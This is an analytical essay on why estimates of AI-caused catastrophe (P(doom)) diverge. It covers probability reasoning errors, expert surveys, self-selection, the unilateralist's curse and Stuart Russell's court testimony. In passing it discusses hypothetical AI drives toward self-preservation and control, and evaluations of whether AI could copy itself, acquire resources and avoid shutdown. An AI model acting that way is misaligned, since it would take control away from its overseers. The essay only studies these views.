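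Carlsmith had anticipated most of this. He said his estimate was a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He also reworked the argument with fewer steps and in terms of survival, but he doubted that this removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in the original six. His best reply is that using fewer steps can also cause errors, since someone who guesses the final probability directly may overlook how many things have to happen.

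Adding up routes to catastrophe can go wrong in the opposite direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating each of many separate routes makes the total far too high. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give about a 10% chance that at least one happens. Someone who puts each at 5%, because 1% feels dismissive, will get about 40%. People rarely write out this calculation and usually just say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, which hides the overestimate.

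Multiplication itself isn't the problem. It gives the right answer when the inputs are right, but it magnifies small errors in them, and the direction of the error depends on which outcome the person chose to split up. *AI Survival Stories* shows how strong this effect is. Its optimist and its pessimist differ ninefold about how likely each layer is to fail, and as a result they differ 6,561-fold about the probability of destruction. (The paper applies this ratio to the chance of survival, which is a slip. On survival, the two differ only by a factor of about three, 99.99% against 34%.)

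### Counting the same evidence more than once

Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so counting the same evidence several times can easily make someone far too confident. Suppose a person starts at even odds and finds five considerations that favour catastrophe, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the five are independent, the odds become 3⁵ = 243 to 1, or a probability of 99.6%. If they are really one consideration in five forms, the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%.

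The same thing happens at the low end. Five independent, equally strong considerations against catastrophe would lower the estimate to 0.4%, but if all five are the same consideration, the right estimate is 25%.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. Each new consideration should be weighted by its likelihood ratio *given everything already counted*. If the first consideration has a ratio of 3 and each of the other four has a ratio of only 1.2 given those before it, the resulting probability is 86%.

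People can mistake one argument about AI for several without wanting a particular answer. A worried person might count an alarming book, a famous scientist's warning and three friends' opinions as five separate reasons, even though the friends got their opinions from the book and the scientist relies on the same argument. Someone who isn't worried might point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, that earlier predictions of doom failed and that economists expect fairly normal growth, but all three could be versions of the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

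How people combine evidence can change their numbers a great deal. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes an estimate built on 11 claims about AI. The claims alone gave 42.22%, and other considerations lowered that to 17.42%. A year earlier, the author had adjusted for such considerations using "Bayes factors" (likelihood ratios), which lowered his estimate by more than a factor of ten. He later decided that this approach had been completely wrong, and dropping it caused most of the increase in his final number since then.

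### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

The steps in these arguments also depend on one another because people judge many of them by a single picture of what AI is. If AI is a tool, it has no goals that could conflict with ours and won't resist being switched off, so several of Carlsmith's steps become very unlikely at once. If it is more like a new species with its own drives, the same steps all become likely. A person who is sure of either picture will tend to give an extreme estimate.

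In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes relying on one such judgment. When he spoke with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he mainly argued that AI could only want to kill us all if it had wants. He now considers his earlier arguments to be among those that come to mind first and already have standard replies, although he remains very uncertain about the risk.

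Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a survey to look for these pictures. Of the 1,090 people he emailed, 111 responded. Roughly two thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated how well they knew four machine learning concepts and four AI safety concepts. They also rated how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a short passage about AI.

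Field concluded that the experts fall into two camps. The "controllable tool" camp thinks that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always switch it off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. This camp also tends to want AGI sooner. The "uncontrollable agent" camp thinks that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

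The tool camp knew less about AI safety. For example, 15% of respondents who knew the concept of scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Scalable oversight means methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Many respondents knew little about the field, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to preserve themselves and gain resources.

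Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. His survey can't show this. Knowing the arguments could make people worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, and some make it their career. The link is also weak in places. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers. The reading passages hardly changed anyone's views, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test and only 87 people got that far.

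The survey is also weak evidence for two separate camps. Field identified them from correlations, but answers would also be correlated if experts were spread evenly along a single line from relaxed to worried. His other figures suggest a good deal of overlap. On whether people overstate catastrophic risks, the average answer was 3.13 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1.19. The standard deviation would have been 2 if half the experts had answered 1 and half had answered 5, and 1.41 if answers had been spread evenly over the five options, so most answers were not at the ends. 43% agreed that people overstate the risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

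At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Field didn't report anyone's P(doom), so we don't know whether the people with the clearest pictures of AI also had the most extreme estimates.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggested that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as if it were unlimited. They might reason that if companies have some incentive to build AI agents, extremely capable agents will appear almost immediately. Similarly, they might conclude that a regulation is worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects, or that a delay gains us nothing if nobody can delay AI forever. She called this a weak and possibly unfair guess. It fits her essay's broader argument that people who fear a world-ending machine should at least consider trying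 to stop anyone from building it.

The six-step calculation shows why this habit would matter. Obstacles that lower the probability of each step from 95% to 80% look weak individually, but together they lower P(doom) from 74% to 26%. Skeptics can make the same mistake by treating an obstacle as absolute. An off switch that works 90% of the time lowers the risk tenfold but doesn't eliminate it.

### When is an extreme estimate justified?

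Statisticians have a rule against giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything except a contradiction or a logical truth. It is called Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to his opponents to consider that they might be mistaken. The rule keeps people from holding a view that no evidence could change, but it allows a probability of one in a trillion, so it barely limits how close to 0 or 1 a sensible estimate can be.

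Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a more demanding limit in 2010, in a paper on risks with low probabilities and high stakes. Their main example was the fear that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. When experts use an argument to show that a disaster has a tiny probability, the argument itself may contain a mistake. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

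P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the risk is one in a million if an argument is sound, there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the argument's estimate. Lowering that estimate would hardly reduce the total risk, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

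The formula also limits high estimates. Someone whose argument implies that catastrophe is certain still has to allow for the chance that the argument is flawed, and for the chance that humanity would survive if it is. The limit at each end depends on how likely the person would consider catastrophe without the argument. The table assumes a 10% chance of a flaw.

| P(doom) if the argument is flawed | Lowest defensible estimate | Highest defensible estimate |
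| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.5% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 99.5% |

The two limits are equally strict only in the middle row. If catastrophe would be unlikely without a special argument for it, estimates can go much closer to zero than to one, and 99% is harder to defend than 1%. For people who consider extinction the normal result of building something smarter than ourselves, 1% is harder to defend. The formula therefore can't settle which side is overconfident, but it shows what someone with an extreme estimate has to believe. With a 10% chance of a flaw in his reasoning, LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% requires him to think that the risk would be below 0.1% even if that reasoning were wrong. Yampolskiy's 99.9%, with the same chance of a flaw, requires him to think that the risk would still be at least 99% if he were wrong.

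Someone could justify an estimate near zero or one with several arguments that are each sufficient on their own. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of containing a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. But arguments about AI often share assumptions, so a second argument often adds much less than it seems to. A long track record would also help. We can be confident that a particular flight won't crash because millions of similar flights have landed safely, but nobody has a comparable record for AI that is more capable than people.

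Very low estimates are much easier to defend for a short period or a narrowly defined disaster. A person could reasonably put the chance of extinction within the next month at far less than 0.01% and the chance within the century at 10%.

### Eight weeks of argument

If honest differences about the steps cause the disagreement, people might agree more after comparing their reasoning at length. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 skeptics of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it to try this. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all subject experts. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk.

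Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median skeptic began with a 0.10% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended with 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Even this small movement wasn't all due to the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

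Moving someone from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208. Five independent considerations with a ratio of 3 each would give a combined ratio of 243, so a handful of moderate differences in judgment could account for the whole gap. But the organizers had chosen these people because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about experts in general.

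The disagreement doesn't seem to come from a lack of effort or understanding. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and both groups could summarize each other's arguments well. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

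The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the disagreement was about things that nobody would observe by 2030.

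Much of the disagreement was about timing and severity. When the organizers asked about the next thousand years, and included large falls in population or well-being, the medians were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned. The typical concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the typical skeptic expected this in 2450. The question about 2100 also counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which excluded a future in which humanity survives and prospers materially but has lost control to AI.

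Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main disagreements behind the estimates for 2100: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. If these were four steps that all had to happen, someone who gave each a 67% chance would reach 20%, and someone who gave each just under 19% would reach 0.12%. The participants didn't calculate their estimates this way, but the example shows that the two groups could be this far apart without either being extreme about any single step.

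The groups also began from different assumptions. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and they were more willing to accept the conclusions of long theoretical arguments. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour by AI systems would have persuaded the skeptics more than further theory.

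One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Learning from peers in this way can be sensible, since people whose judgment you trust may have noticed something you missed. But peers who all react to the same report provide little more evidence than one of them would. Rosenberg and colleagues say non-epistemic factors such as motivated reasoning may also have kept the groups apart, but they didn't measure anyone's motives.

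## How far does self-selection explain the gap between groups of experts?

People choose their jobs partly because of what they already believe. Two groups of AI researchers can therefore give very different estimates even if nobody in either group has ever changed their mind.

### A thousand researchers

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, 500 put the probability of catastrophe at 2%, 300 at 10% and 200 at 50%. Those who aren't worried are more willing to join companies that develop advanced AI, so 40% of the 2% group join one, compared with 20% of the 10% group and 5% of the 50% group. The shares who go into safety research instead are 1%, 10% and 50%, respectively.

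| Group | At 2% | At 10% | At 50% | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All researchers | 500 | 300 | 200 | 14% |
| AI developers | 200 | 60 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Safety researchers | 5 | 30 | 100 | 39% |
| Everyone else | 295 | 210 | 90 | 12% |

The safety researchers' mean is seven times the developers' mean. The medians are even further apart, at 50% and 2%.

Someone who knew how likely each kind of person was to join could correct the distortion. The ten developers who estimated 50% are 5% of the people with that view, so there are 200 such people in total. In practice, nobody knows these rates, and no correction is possible if a group contains none of the worried people.

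Sorting moves people between groups without changing their beliefs. Nobody in the example starts below 2%, so if the developers' mean were 1%, some of them would have to have changed their minds or be stating a number they don't believe. Sorting also doesn't explain why the researchers started out at 2%, 10% and 50%.

### Choosing a field and an employer

Even weak self-selection might produce a large gap. Attending an evening event takes far less commitment than choosing a career, yet the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave far higher estimates than AI researchers. Differences between the surveys may explain part of that gap, but few attendees can have had much money at stake.

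Among Field's respondents, agreement with the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks averaged 1.57 out of 5 for safety researchers, 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The safety researchers' averages on all nine of his statements are multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. Even so, the gap between them and the academics is more than three times what chance would typically produce with groups of these sizes. The gap between academics and people in industry is no larger than chance would typically produce. Field's industry group included engineers at any kind of company, so this second comparison is weak evidence about the companies building the most advanced AI.

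Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. This may not lower estimates of catastrophe, because someone who expects AI to become extremely capable has reason both to enter the field and to consider AI more dangerous than other people do.

Some of the most direct evidence about employers dates from May 2021 and is now mainly of historical interest. That month, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organizations, and 44 answered. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answer was 40% and the median 30%.

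The mean answer was 80% among the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI and 21% among those at OpenAI. Self-selection could easily produce this gap, because someone who thinks advanced AI will almost certainly go wrong is unlikely to join a company that is building it. But OpenAI's staff also had more to gain from AI's success than MIRI's did, and people at both places heard their colleagues' views every day. A survey that asks each person once can't separate these explanations.

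Bensinger's results surprised others in the field. They were roughly the fourth highest of about 15 estimates one researcher had collected. A 2020 survey of 75 people from a similar population had found a mean estimate of 23% and a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Its question also covered deliberate misuse, so its answers should have been higher than Bensinger's.

One explanation was that the two surveys had reached different people. MIRI staff were 19% of the respondents who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 2% in the earlier one. Removing the five MIRI respondents lowers his mean from 40% to about 35%. Also removing the 17 people who named no employer, some of whom may have worked at MIRI, lowers it to 28%. So the mix of employers might account for 30% to 70% of the gap between the surveys. The upper figure is on the high side, because the people who named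 no employer were unusually worried, and dropping them lowers the mean even if none of them worked at MIRI.

The answer format may explain some of the rest of the gap. Bensinger let people write any number, while the 2020 survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. He pointed out that such a list makes low answers look more normal.

### Leaving

Departures would lower the developers' average only modestly. If half of the ten most worried developers in the example resign, the mean among the rest falls from 5.6% to 4.7%. It can't fall much further, because few worried people joined.

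Comparing current and former staff would be much more misleading. Everyone who left puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, while those who stayed average 4.7%. It would look as if people recognised the danger once their employer stopped paying them, although nobody had changed their mind.

Employees may stay at or leave an AI company for reasons other than how likely they think catastrophe is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, according to SMARTmania. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. If other employees reason as Nanda does, a company could keep people who think AI is very dangerous and lose people who are less worried but don't think their work reduces the risks.

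### Answering a survey

For its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio. About nine in ten people didn't reply, so unless we assume something about their views, the results are consistent with almost any overall opinion in the whole group.

A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post about the 2023 survey, suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying each more, perhaps $100, to raise the response rate. Paul Christiano asked how large the non-response bias was likely to be.

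In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be 34%. For their true share to be 10%, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply. Non-response could easily have moved the median, but serious concern would be rare among AI researchers only if the bias were extreme.

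AI Impacts argues that self-selection bias is small. Its 2023 survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It also offered respondents payment, which gives people with no interest in the topic a reason to reply. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any.

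The best check on self-selection is to look at respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as the whole sample's. This is strong evidence that safety enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence that the survey wasn't skewed by researchers who find all such speculation silly and deleted the invitation. They may not have thought much about the topic either, and we can't tell from this check what they would have said.

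AI Impacts found that some groups replied less often. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate made the survey's results slightly less alarming.

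The older surveys offer another weak check on self-selection. A somewhat smaller share of researchers replied in 2023 than to the 2016 survey described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), but the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was the same. If self-selection caused a large bias, the median might have changed, although a real change in opinion could have hidden the effect.

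Besides the people who don't respond, the survey misses some who are never invited. AI Impacts finds researchers through the venues where they publish, and frontier AI companies have been publishing less in those venues. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks these companies' researchers are probably underrepresented. These researchers have the largest financial stakes, so the survey is least informative about the group whose possible bias matters most here.

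Smaller panels depend even more on whom the organizers choose. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel that deliberately recruits prominent people policymakers would consult, including highly cited scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier companies and policy experts from non-profits.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had qualified through accurate forecasting, whereas people can become experts on AI's risks because they already fear AI. Some of the gap between the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% could therefore have existed before the experts studied the field. How much depends on how many of them entered it because they were worried.

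### Being quoted

News coverage also affects which experts readers hear from. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported the warnings of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) featured nine experts warning of disaster. Articles about warnings select experts who are giving them, so the number of experts in an article doesn't show how common their view is.

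Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of AI labs and had published 12 of them by autumn 2026. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that its sample includes too many members of safety teams.

In the example of 1,000 researchers, suppose reporters are three times as likely to quote someone whose estimate is 50% as anyone else. The average quoted estimate would be 24%, compared with 14% among all the researchers.

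Worried people may also volunteer their views more readily. Bensinger noticed that respondents with high estimates left many more comments explaining their answers, though he didn't know why. But he thought people were generally more likely to publicise low estimates, because someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crank. His own anonymous survey fits this idea, since its results were higher than most estimates published under people's names. Three earlier anonymous surveys count against it, because their results were lower than his.

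This filter may have changed direction since then. The 2026 list of public figures contains a larger share of very high estimates than the anonymous surveys do. As more well-known scientists give high estimates, the next person presumably risks less by giving one.

### When the most optimistic person decides

A different kind of selection occurs when any one person can act without the others' agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who could each start a project that would affect everyone. These people all want what is best for everyone, but each makes an honest error in estimating the project's value.

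Let V be the project's true value and N the number of people. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and each goes ahead if their estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x, one person holds back with probability F(−V), so

P(at least one person goes ahead) = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the project is harmful, with V = −1, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would go ahead 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%.

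In the unilateralist's curse, the person who goes ahead with a project is the one who most overestimated its value. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues stress that the unilateralist's curse doesn't require self-interest or any bias in the group's average estimate.

If the curse applies to AI, the people who build a risky system will tend to underestimate its danger even if they are all honest. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% risk, and ten potential founders make independent errors that typically multiply or divide the odds by about three. The most optimistic of them would typically put the risk at about 2%. If that person starts the company, its founder will have a low estimate that wasn't influenced by money.

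One remedy is for each person to assume they are the most optimistic in the group and ask whether the project would still look worthwhile. In one version of the model, each of four people should go ahead only if their estimate of the project's value is at least one standard deviation above zero.

Several founders of AI companies don't fit this pattern, because they were worried from early on. Elon Musk had warned publicly about AI before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Shane Legg gave his 5–50% estimate about a year after he co-founded DeepMind. Musk and Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei both give estimates at or above the typical AI researcher's 10%.

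The curse can still apply to them, but to their estimate of how much good their own involvement does. V is the value of building compared with not building, so someone who expects rivals to build AI anyway can consider the technology very dangerous and still want to take part. A founder might think that the risk is 25% without her company and 20% with it. Selection would then favour people who overestimate this benefit, and their P(doom) could be high.

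Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example of this. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He first decided to tell nobody, because he considered the discovery a threat to mankind. When war broke out, he came to fear a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He had been right about how dangerous the bomb was, but he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project.

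### Telling sorting apart from motivated reasoning

Self-selection can't explain why one person's estimate changes, as Dan Hendrycks's did, or why different question wordings produced different medians when AI Impacts assigned them at random. It might explain why the skeptics and the concerned participants began their eight-week debate in 2023 so far apart, but not why they ended it almost as far apart.

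But in a single survey, sorting and motivated reasoning can produce nearly the same mean. In the example above, sorting alone gave the 270 developers a mean of 5.6%. If beliefs had instead had no influence on who joined, 27% of each group would have joined. If everyone who joined then lowered their estimate as if they had seen evidence against catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of 3.5, their mean would be 5.7%. The two explanations differ in the developers' mean before they joined, which would be 14% with motivated reasoning alone and 5.6% with sorting alone.

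The most useful data would therefore be estimates from the same people before and after they change jobs. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) shows that such data can be collected. Zhang and colleagues contacted people who had answered the 2016 survey and matched 49 people's answers three years apart. But even if one in five of them had moved to an AI company in between, that would be only about ten people. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys its members every month, including staff at frontier companies, so it could eventually follow more people through such moves.

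If someone's estimate changes after they join a company, the cause could still be unpublished results, as in Lena's case, or daily contact with colleagues who have already decided the work is worth doing. A better test would compare employees who receive shares with employees who do the same work and see the same results but receive only a salary. People may also talk themselves into a lower estimate while hoping for a job offer, so the first estimate should date from before they applied. Applicants whom the company almost hired would also be a useful comparison, because they wanted the same job but never received the money.

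## What has Stuart Russell said about zero estimates and financial motives?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has warned for more than a decade that people could lose control of advanced AI. He often talks about the money behind AI. But in his 2026 interviews with NDTV, the opinions he offered a US court and the passages reporters have quoted from his deposition, he doesn't claim that people put the risk at zero because of money.

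The closest Russell comes to addressing financial motives for zero estimates is a remark about Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In September 2026, Russell told NDTV he was disappointed that Zuckerberg disagreed with calls to slow AI development, and that President Trump considered the whole story about AI risk a hoax. Few people have more money at stake in AI than Zuckerberg, but all Russell said about Zuckerberg's reasons was "He has a different view."

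Russell has been answering people who dismiss the risk for much longer than that. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) reproduces the abstract of a public lecture Russell gave in Cambridge, which mentions that some in mainstream AI were dismissive. He returned to the subject in 2019, in his book *Human Compatible* and an essay for IEEE Spectrum.

### The deposition

Russell gave sworn pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 as an expert witness hired by Elon Musk's lawyers in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded the company and accuses it of breaking its promise to remain a nonprofit.

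PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the testimony at length. When asked for a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on extinction risk from AGI, Russell called that "the right question" but didn't offer a method. "I can't say where the other widely quoted risk estimates come from," he said. His example was a 25% estimate, which PC Gamer attributes to the economist Daron Acemoglu. Russell took it to be a best guess based on everything Acemoglu knew about the technology, safety research and likely regulation.

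Some less worried experts agree with him about the numbers. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra who thinks the situation is still controllable, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report published by Prothom Alo.

Russell was more definite about how much risk people should accept. He thought humanity would consider something closer to 1 in 100 million per year reasonable, comparable to the background risk from asteroids. The columnist Koch reports that Russell concluded we are "off by a factor of 10m", because some chief executives acknowledge a risk of about one in ten. That factor compares a yearly risk with one that has no time span. If the 10% is spread over a decade, it is about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's limit. Over a century, it is about 100,000 times the limit.

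Even the lowest estimates don't obviously meet this standard. LeCun puts the risk at less than 0.01%. A risk of exactly 0.01% over a century would be one in a million per year, which is a hundred times higher than Russell would accept. His case for strict regulation therefore depends on whether anyone can show that the risk is tiny, not on whether 10% is a good estimate. Only people whose estimates are very close to zero claim that the risk is that small.

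The judge kept the extinction probabilities in Russell's report from the jury. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Musk confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own opinion. The judge also excluded Russell's opinion that AI risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately, partly because an expert can't just pass on other people's unsupported numbers. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that she later told the lawyers Russell couldn't discuss extinction or catastrophe in front of the jury either. She was ruling on what belonged in a trial about a charity's promises, so her decisions aren't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

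The judge did allow Russell's opinion that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the safety risks. OpenAI objected that this opinion rested on his "say-so" and an anonymous news article. She disagreed, pointing to his experience and the evidence he cited of massive private investment in AI.

In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman reports Russell's estimate of the financial incentive: AGI is worth about $15 quadrillion today, more than a hundred times the world's annual economic output. Russell was explaining why companies keep building AI, not why anyone considers it safe, and people can build it without considering it safe. Gilman writes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else did.

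### Does money explain estimates of zero?

Someone who wants to argue that a financial interest produced an estimate of zero needs four premises:

1. The person has a financial interest in AI.
2. A low estimate serves that interest.
3. The interest lowered the number, either in the person's own mind or in what they say publicly.
4. Without the interest, the number would have been much higher.

Some of the best-known people with very low estimates do have a financial interest in AI. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. But so do Musk, Amodei and many others who give 10% or more. A very low estimate also doesn't require a stake in AI, since the superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%, did not qualify through jobs in the field.

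Whether a low estimate serves someone's financial interest depends on what they own. Strict safety rules could cost any AI company money, but a large company can spread the cost of a license over far more customers than a start-up. An investor in many small companies therefore has a clearer reason to want low estimates than the head of a market leader, who might gain from rules that keep competitors out. It also isn't obvious what anyone gains by saying 0% instead of 1%, since both sound reassuring.

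The hardest premise to support is that the financial interest lowered the estimate. It requires evidence that someone's estimate changed after they acquired the interest, or that they say different things in public and in private. I don't know of documented evidence of either for Andreessen or LeCun, and Russell's evidence about incentives doesn't supply it. If anything, his favourite examples count against a simple version of the charge. In a later interview with NDTV, he said that the chief executives of the leading AI companies estimate a 10%, 20%, 30% or even 50% chance of extinction if they succeed. They have some of the largest financial stakes in the industry, and evidently this hasn't reduced their public estimates to zero.

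Russell's summary is too broad, though. The public list of P(doom) estimates records Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis as saying only that the risk is more than 0%, and it doesn't include Zuckerberg. The executives who do give high numbers might have given even higher ones if they had no financial stake.

The last premise is about how far a financial interest can move an estimate. To move someone from 10% to 0.01%, it would need the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,100. Moving them from the superforecasters' 0.38% to 0.01% would take a ratio of only 38. So money could more easily explain why a skeptic says "practically zero" instead of "well under 1%" than why they disagree with someone who says 10%.

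### Does money explain the warnings?

In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen made the opposite charge, that people warn about AI because they profit from doing so. He drew a comparison with alcohol prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported prohibition because they believed alcohol was harmful, while bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software. He also wrote that professional AI risk researchers are paid to be pessimistic.

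His argument needs the same four premises and has similar problems. He identifies people who would profit from regulation, but no one whose estimate rose for that reason. The argument also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in the start-ups he says such rules would hurt.

OpenAI's lawyers made a version of the charge against Russell when they asked the court to exclude his testimony. They called him a "prominent AI doomer" who had "made a career" of giving public lectures about AI killing off humanity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. They also described his views as speculative and alarmist.

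The Midas Project, a group critical of OpenAI, pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. OpenAI's charter also expresses the fear that companies will race to build AGI without adequate safety precautions, although its lawyers argued that this concern was irrelevant to the case. (The Midas Project has its own quarrel with the company, which had demanded its communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees.)

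The contradiction isn't quite as bad as it looks. A risk can deserve priority even if nobody can estimate it well enough for a jury. Lawyers also write motions to win, so this one is poor evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe. "Made a career" is also a strange description of someone who, according to the judge, has studied AI for nearly fifty years.

Musk's warnings attract suspicion because he owns a competing AI company, xAI. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that Altman accuses him of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit xAI. The judge in their case noted that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks. The US District Court for the Northern District of California also allowed evidence about xAI at trial because his possible financial incentives were "directly at issue". Those incentives bear on why he sued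 and could also give him a reason to make OpenAI sound dangerous.

In September 2026, the charge of financial motives came to focus on selling shares. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list on the stock market when Jacob Coxon resigned and Evan Hubinger supported his warning. According to Axios, some people treated Hubinger's post as "fear marketing". Skeptics cited by AFP said that frightening claims make AI look powerful and worth investing in. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

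Hall also supplied a good objection to her own suggestion when she said she would plead with investors not to put money into a company with such values. If warnings drive investors away, they are bad marketing. They could still attract other investors, who might take them to mean that the product will soon be more capable than any human, but none of these critics offers evidence of which effect is larger.

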